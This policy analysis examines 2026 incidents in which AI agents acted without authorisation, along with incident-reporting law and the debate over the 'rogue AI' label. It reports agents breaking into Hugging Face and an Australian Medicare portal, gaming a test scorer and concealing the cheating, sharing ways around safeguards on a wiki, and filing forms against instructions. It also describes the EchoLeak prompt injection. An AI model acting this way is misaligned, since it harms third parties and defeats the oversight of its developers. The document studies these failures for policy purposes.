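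The last condition is the hardest to meet. The deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law lists a model's "evading the control of its frontier developer" among the ways a catastrophe could begin, which is an argument for reporting. But Arnold and Llerena consider an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries far from a disaster of that size. They also point out that a company often can't tell whether an incident reveals a greater risk until somebody has investigated it, which is what the report is supposed to make possible.

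The wording doesn't clearly exclude the attack, but OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not reporting it, and the state agreed. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether Cal OES had received any reports (CalMatters transcript, 2026). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, did not answer directly, but said that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He had already told the committee that the information about the summer's incidents came from voluntary disclosures.

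Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published the evidence about disguised steps. That evidence doesn't seem to have changed the state's view. In September a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), so outsiders can't easily check whether any company has filed one. Cal OES must publish its first annual report on these incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

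Even a compulsory report might have contained very little. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company could complete the form truthfully without mentioning impossible tasks, rewards for cheating or the warning on 27 June.

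Earlier proposals came closer to listing causes. SB 1047, a bill by Wiener that Newsom vetoed in 2024, listed incidents in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request, and critical failures of technical controls. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar list. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. He may be right, since nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. But SB 1047 also required an incident to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

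OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Another possible gap is which models the law covers. At the August hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that one of the models in her company's own incidents was not a frontier model, and suggested reconsidering how much training makes a model count as frontier.

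### Would European law have covered it?

Article 73 would not have applied to the July attack, because OpenAI's agents were not a high-risk system on the European market. The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since August 2025, those rules have required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

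That seems to describe the attack well, but the AI Act exempts testing done before a model reaches the market, and most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. The exemption is less likely to cover the others, which ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The breach would also have to amount to one of the harms in the Act's definition, most plausibly serious harm to property. Any report to the Commission would have been confidential, and the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

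### Why reports start with the harm

Reporting rules begin with harm because people can usually observe it long before they understand its cause. On 13 July Hugging Face knew that an intruder had been in its servers, but not whose agents were responsible. Four days later OpenAI was still asking whether it was one of the victims.

A rule that required an incident's cause to be reported immediately could put a wrong explanation on the official record. If SB 53 had applied, and OpenAI had counted 15 days from its disclosure on 21 July, its report would have been due on 5 August. The usual explanation then was that the agents had been looking for the test's answers. The California State Assembly's background paper for the August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), repeats that explanation. The outside investigators did not report until 26 August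 that many of the agents had mainly been trying to learn about the scorer.

When reporting starts from harm, the government may never hear about a dangerous failure that happened to do no damage. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Including near misses would mean more work for companies and for the officials who read the reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing this burden by letting companies report less urgent incidents periodically or in aggregate.

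Aviation investigators handle unknown causes by reporting in stages. Under international rules, the country investigating a serious crash normally issues a preliminary report of the facts within 30 days. The final report, which gives the causes, should follow within a year if possible. The EU has adopted a similar sequence for AI. Its template for a first report includes the question "What is the likely cause?" but leaves the definitive answer to the final report, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The Code of Practice requires companies to submit the final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, whereas California's law doesn't require a second report.

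A final report also has room for more than one cause. Ezell and colleagues describe a system that aviation investigators use to classify human errors at four levels. The July attack was the work of software, but the levels fit it surprisingly well:

| Level in the aviation system | A possible entry for the July attack |
|---|---|
| Organisational influences | OpenAI connected its sandboxes to a shared service with internet access |
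| Unsafe supervision | Staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June |
| Preconditions | Agents received tasks that no model had solved |
| Unsafe acts | Agents broke into Hugging Face |

An investigator who fills in all four rows doesn't have to choose between calling the attack a technical failure and calling it a management failure, as they would have to in a database with a single field for cause.

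### What an investigation of an agent needs

The draft Code of Practice that Ezell and colleagues examined in 2025 required companies to provide a "root cause analysis", but the EU had not explained how to do one or what evidence to use. Ezell and colleagues proposed a method that divides the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. *System factors* come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, rewards and standing instructions. *Contextual factors* come from the particular job, such as an ambiguous request, a malicious web page or a tool with excessive permissions. *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in how the agent noticed, interpreted, decided or acted. The term describes only behaviour and does not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

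These groups don't match the four failure types exactly, but they show an investigator which records to request. For the $40,000 payment, the most useful ones would be:

| Possible cause | Group | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's lie, or white text on an invoice | Contextual | The user's messages and exact copies of what the agent read |
| Poisoned invoices in the training data | System | Records of the training data and of changes between model versions |
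| A flawed score and a generous payment limit | System and contextual | The scoring rules, the company's instructions and the agent's permissions |
| A learned tendency to acquire computing capacity | System | Training records and access to the same model version for new tests |
| A misread digit | Cognitive | The invoice image and the agent's written reasoning |

An agent's written reasoning can help with every row, because it may mention an instruction, a goal or a false assumption. But it is only a clue, since it doesn't always reflect what produced the agent's actions.

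EchoLeak shows how little outsiders can establish without these records. In 2025 security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that this was a prompt injection and that Copilot's filters had not stopped it, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instruction for a genuine request or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. A better filter might be enough in the first case, but in the second the developer would also have reason to change the model's training.

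Ezell and colleagues recommend putting basic facts in the first report, including the exact model version and the tools the agent could use. The developer and the company using the agent should keep full logs and more sensitive documents and give them to investigators on request. For a severe incident, investigators might also need access to the model itself to rerun what happened.

No existing arrangement provides all of this. Researchers can use public databases to compare incidents across companies, but the databases lack the internal records. Developers have the records but little reason to publish unflattering findings. A government can require companies to hand over evidence and can compare cases, but it may not have enough staff who can analyse an AI agent. If the evidence stays confidential, the public needs some way to check the government's conclusions. Ezell and colleagues suggest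 publishing part of the data or regular summaries of trends.

The records also have to still exist when somebody asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues were writing, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Under agreements with some business customers, it normally stored nothing. If the furniture maker noticed the missing $40,000 only at its next quarterly audit, the developer might already have deleted the conversation that would show whether the clerk had lied.

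## Did the "rogue AI" label mislead governments in 2026?

The "rogue AI" label confused parts of the political debate in 2026, but there is little evidence that it made any government measure worse. Officials often used the label and then asked reasonable questions about what had caused an incident. The evidence is incomplete because several measures were still secret or unfinished in early December.

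### The first responses

The US government began its main response before the public knew about the Hugging Face attack. In June President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework under which the government would review the most advanced AI models. On 4 August companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia discussed the framework at the White House and accepted it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) linked the meeting to incidents in which models "seemingly went rogue". The July disclosures may have made the companies more willing to agree, but they can't be why the government acted in June.

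The review happens before a model is released, so it could catch a model that would help criminals, or one that misbehaves in ways testers can reproduce. It would probably have missed the July attack, which mostly involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Outsiders can't check this, because the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked Trump on 9 September to release it.

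Some early statements in Congress mixed different kinds of failure. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told a hearing that one of the company's models had broken out of its sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. In her next sentence she warned that AI can design viruses, toxins and biological weapons, and she later spoke of "malign actors" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). She wanted federal scientists, including biological and nuclear experts, to lead the testing of advanced models. Such testing is a sensible precaution against a hostile user who wants a weapon, but it wouldn't fix impossible tasks or rewards for cheating. Her witness, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, supported government testing but added that each threat "has its own supply chain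 and ecosystem".

Other members of Congress were more precise when they wrote to Anthropic on 10 August about its own incidents. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar repeated a question that the company hadn't answered, about whether anyone at Anthropic or the testing firm Irregular had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July and who was supposed to read the logs. The letter also asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs until METR had finished its review. These questions are about faulty tests and poor supervision, and they make sense whether or not an AI system had any aim of its own.

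### A wiki, a Medicare portal and a murder tip

In late August, two outside researchers found thousands of edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a volunteer-run German wiki in May and June. The agents had used the site as a message board and shared ways around OpenAI's safeguards, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). The site's volunteers had spent part of June deleting the pages.

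The next disclosure involved the Australian government. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which ran without the usual safeguards, to research the country's medical spending. On 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into another agency's portal of Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't notify the agency until 10 September. OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and the news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office.

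Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. He also announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies hadn't noticed the breach (AsiaOne, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). *Breached!* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese raised the case in a speech at the United Nations and that the breach may have affected three other government systems. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review and moved the data to more secure systems. It plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

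Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles compared the data to something behind a low fence that the agent had climbed. "It wasn't asked to. That's our concern here," he said. He fairly summarized a specification failure in which the agent used unintended means. Stronger security will help against human thieves as well as AI agents, but it won't change the training that made the agent willing to bypass security.

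On 9 October Anthropic reported that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. In a test, the model had to make up example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a site where the public can share information about killings, and filled in the form. The tip went into the site's spam and never reached investigators (ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

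CP24's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026), a Reuters story, called the false tip "the latest incident of an AI model going rogue". But the model does not seem to have been rebelling against anything. It was told to invent and perform a task on a page of the police website, and filling in the form was a natural response, so the fault was probably in running the test on real websites.

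Other incidents in Anthropic's report fit the word "rogue" better. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) describes one agent that submitted a federal government form after being told not to, and another that exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour it reported "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The "rogue AI" label therefore covered both an agent that did roughly what its instructions described and one that did what its instructions prohibited. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such misbehaviour less likely, which could reduce persistence but wouldn't stop a tester from directing an obedient model to a police website.

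### One hearing, two kinds of attack

The Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing on 30 September dealt with two very different dangers. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos described the attempted attack on Monterrey's water utility, in which a human attacker used AI throughout. Chris Painter, METR's president, described the agents that attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

The other witnesses mostly proposed separate remedies for the two. Gaudette wanted better sharing of information about attacks and a clear federal contact for utilities, many of which lack the staff to monitor their networks. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wanted independent researchers to have employee-level access to AI companies throughout a model's development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, wanted companies to disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they devote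 to safety research (LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

Speakers at the hearing were less careful about deception. The investigators had found that the July agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer and rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. At the hearing, Painter said the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, and Hobbhahn said researchers were already seeing "scheming", in which models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals (Liu). Both statements are defensible, but a senator who heard them together could easily conclude that the agents had been plotting against OpenAI's staff.

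Senators also argued about whether stricter rules would let China get ahead. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China would let AI agents operate unchecked, given how heavily it restricts the internet. The dispute matters most for failures that arise when companies rush to train more powerful models, and much less for problems like default passwords at a water utility, which the utility can change regardless of what China does.

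On the day of the hearing, the heads of leading AI companies visited Trump. Several of them have signed up to voluntary testing under a White House document called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The main responses differ a good deal in which failures they could prevent:

| Response | Failures it mainly addresses | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| White House review and voluntary testing | Hostile users, and bad habits that testers can reproduce | Attacks during a company's own tests; companies that refuse to take part |
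| Cantwell's proposal for federal testing | Hostile users who want weapons | Impossible tasks and flawed rewards |
| Letters to Anthropic from members of Congress | Specification failures and weak supervision of tests | Hostile users |
| Australia's rapid review and more secure systems | Break-ins to government systems, whatever the cause | Training that rewards agents for getting around limits |
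| Gaudette's proposals for utilities | Hostile users and other intruders | Faults inside the model |
| Hobbhahn's and Kokotajlo's proposals | Specification failures and emergent goals | People who run their own copy of a model |
| Hawley and Murphy's liability bill | Hacking by AI agents, whatever the cause | Harm without hacking, such as a false police tip |

### The case against the label

Critics mainly complained that the word "rogue" makes AI harder to control and that it protects companies. Anil Seth made the first complaint in August, when he wrote that humanlike language such as "going rogue" makes control "much harder than it already is". He told the BBC that in Anthropic's case the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do" (Ahmed). If people picture a wilful agent, they may overlook a simple remedy such as disconnecting the test machine from the internet.

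Anthropic's four break-ins fit Seth's description fairly well, because a configuration mistake had connected an assigned hacking exercise to real systems. When the company disclosed the fourth, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributed it to the misconfiguration and "not a model deciding to break out", while SecurityWeek headlined its report *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. But the instructions don't explain everything, since hints that the target was real had little effect on Mythos 5 in Anthropic's reruns, even though nobody had told it to ignore them.

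The second complaint is often linked to Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, and her phrase "accountability laundering". She described a "shell game" in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each say that nobody knows yet who is responsible. She was speaking about AI in general, in Barcelona before the summer's incidents, and Ahmed, not Crawford, applied the phrase to "going rogue". The label does give companies something else to blame, the AI itself. But a finer classification could also help them avoid blame, because a developer could call a loss a specification failure and blame the customer's instructions.

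The journalist Eoin Higgins wrote in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026) that the word "only lets companies like OpenAI off the hook". He argued that "rogue" implies an agent independently decided to do something prohibited, whereas OpenAI's agents had been doing ordinary research and nobody seemed to have prohibited hacking. An OpenAI spokesperson had said that most of the activity reviewed so far came from routine research tasks. Higgins also noted that the tens of thousands of incidents then under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic included some in which testers were trying to make models misbehave.

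He is right that a missing restriction is the company's fault, but his description doesn't fit every incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often acknowledged that their instructions prohibited it, and Anthropic's agent submitted a form against instructions. His "easy solution" of telling agents not to hack would therefore help only sometimes. He also suggests that OpenAI left out a ban on hacking to see whether agents would try it, but he gives no direct evidence for this.

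The word "rogue" also mostly failed to protect the companies from officials, if they had hoped it would. Senator Hawley mocked AI executives for saying that their product was out of control and then adding, "But we're not responsible for it". He opposed the antitrust exemption they wanted and proposed making developers liable. Albanese blamed OpenAI. The FTC opened an inquiry, and its chairman rejected any humanlike language about agents.

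### The case for the label

The "rogue AI" label described a real danger. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. After its own incident, the UK AI Security Institute said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. A drier phrase such as "software fault" would not have conveyed that the software found its own way past a barrier, which is what made these cases unusual.

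People also needed a word for these incidents before they knew the causes, which is also why reporting rules start from the harm. Hobbhahn told senators, "These are our warning shots," and added that the world might not be so lucky next time. In October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also spoke of "early warning shots", according to Cross. If they are right, getting Congress's attention in July was worthwhile, even with an imprecise word.

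This is a good argument for a label that doesn't depend on the cause, but a weaker argument for "rogue", which suggests one. "Unauthorised actions by AI agents" would have been just as accurate in July, though it would probably have attracted less attention.

Calling an AI system "rogue" doesn't have to excuse anybody. Newspapers called Kweku Adoboli a "rogue trader" after he lost about $2.3 billion at the Swiss bank UBS, and in 2012 British regulators fined the bank £29.7 million for its weak controls. An employer can be responsible for a rogue employee, and people can think about AI agents the same way.

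### Does wording change whom people blame?

Critics of the label assume that describing AI in human terms shifts blame from companies to machines. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary published two months before the Hugging Face attack, warned of this effect in policy and recommended plainer, operational terms. Experiments on the effect have produced conflicting results, and none of those described here tested the word "rogue".

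Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They analysed answers from 815 people in the United States, most of whom read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read a version that described AI in humanlike terms, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read a neutral version about "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms, and answered questions about losing control of AI.

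The wording had little or no effect on these views. Another 97 people read articles that openly warned of AI's dangers, and their views did change, so the survey could detect a shift. But the main texts were calm explanations of the technology, and a headline about a rogue agent breaking into a hospital might affect readers differently.

Some other studies did find an effect. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested sentences that make the AI the actor, such as saying that Google's Gemini "can understand". Petersen reports that this wording led all participants to hold the company less responsible, and led those with little experience of AI to hold the AI more responsible. The findings may conflict because wording affects how people judge a particular system without changing their general opinions,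 which Hou and colleagues measured. In that case, a "rogue" headline could shift blame for the incident it describes.

Presenting an AI as humanlike also seems to affect how people assign blame. In an experiment summarised in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, the researcher sometimes gave an AI a name, age, height and hobby. Participants who saw more of a human mind in the AI blamed it more, and blamed the company less when they had to divide the blame. Mello and colleagues asked 430 people about a home assistant and found that a humanlike presentation increased blame for the assistant. People who held the AI more responsible also tended to hold the company less responsible. The correlation was strong (−0.68), but it doesn't show that the presentation caused people to excuse the company.

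Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied the cause of the harm instead of the wording. They wrote three stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts. About 54 people read each story and rated the AI's and the user's blame from 0 to 100.

| Story | Closest failure | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | Hostile user | 47 | 87 |
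| The user asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | Unintended means | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides to seek power and hacks to pay for it | Emergent goal | 73 | 49 |

People clearly distinguished a hostile user from the other two cases, but they assigned almost the same blame whether or not the AI had a goal of its own. So even an accurate description of the cause might not change whom the public blames for these two kinds of failure. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. Participants saw the developer as an important cause, which reduced the causal role they gave the user but not the one they gave the AI.

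None of these studies measured which policies people would support, so there is no good experimental evidence that the label leads voters or officials to favor the wrong remedy. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could escape blame by pointing to their AI "agent", but acknowledges that controlled and long-term research is still needed. A useful experiment would give people the same account of the Medicare breach under two headlines, one about a rogue agent and one about OpenAI's testing, and ask which remedy they prefer.

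### Did merging the types make any measure worse?

If the label did harm, it most plausibly did so in testing policy. Cantwell cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for more government testing, but that attack, the UK institute's incident and Anthropic's four break-ins all happened during tests. More tests without better isolation would create more opportunities for the same failure. A senator thinking mainly about criminals and weapons could miss this risk. Thinking about impossible tasks and open connections would instead lead a senator to ask for isolation first, as Hassabis did in October. Still, Cantwell only made a proposal, and there is no sign that any government began careless testing because of it.

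The White House framework may have a similar gap if it covers only models about to be released. The "rogue AI" label is unlikely to be the cause, since Trump ordered the framework before the July disclosures, but outsiders can't rule out that the summer's headlines shaped the final version.

Hawley and Murphy's bill deliberately treats the different kinds of failure alike, which is reasonable because a break-in does the victim the same harm whatever caused it. The bill is about hacking, so it would have left out the false murder tip even if the problem had a better name.

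The label could have affected which failures officials noticed. None of the responses in the table deals mainly with data poisoning, perhaps because "rogue" draws attention to agents that seem to act by themselves. A simpler explanation is that officials read about a new break-in every few weeks but about no comparable poisoning attack.

Officials complained most consistently about late disclosure. Australia waited almost three months to hear about the Medicare breach, and Philadelphia's police waited nearly as long to hear about the false tip. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents might never become public. This complaint was about the companies' conduct and would have been just as valid if a hostile user or a poisoned model had caused the incidents.
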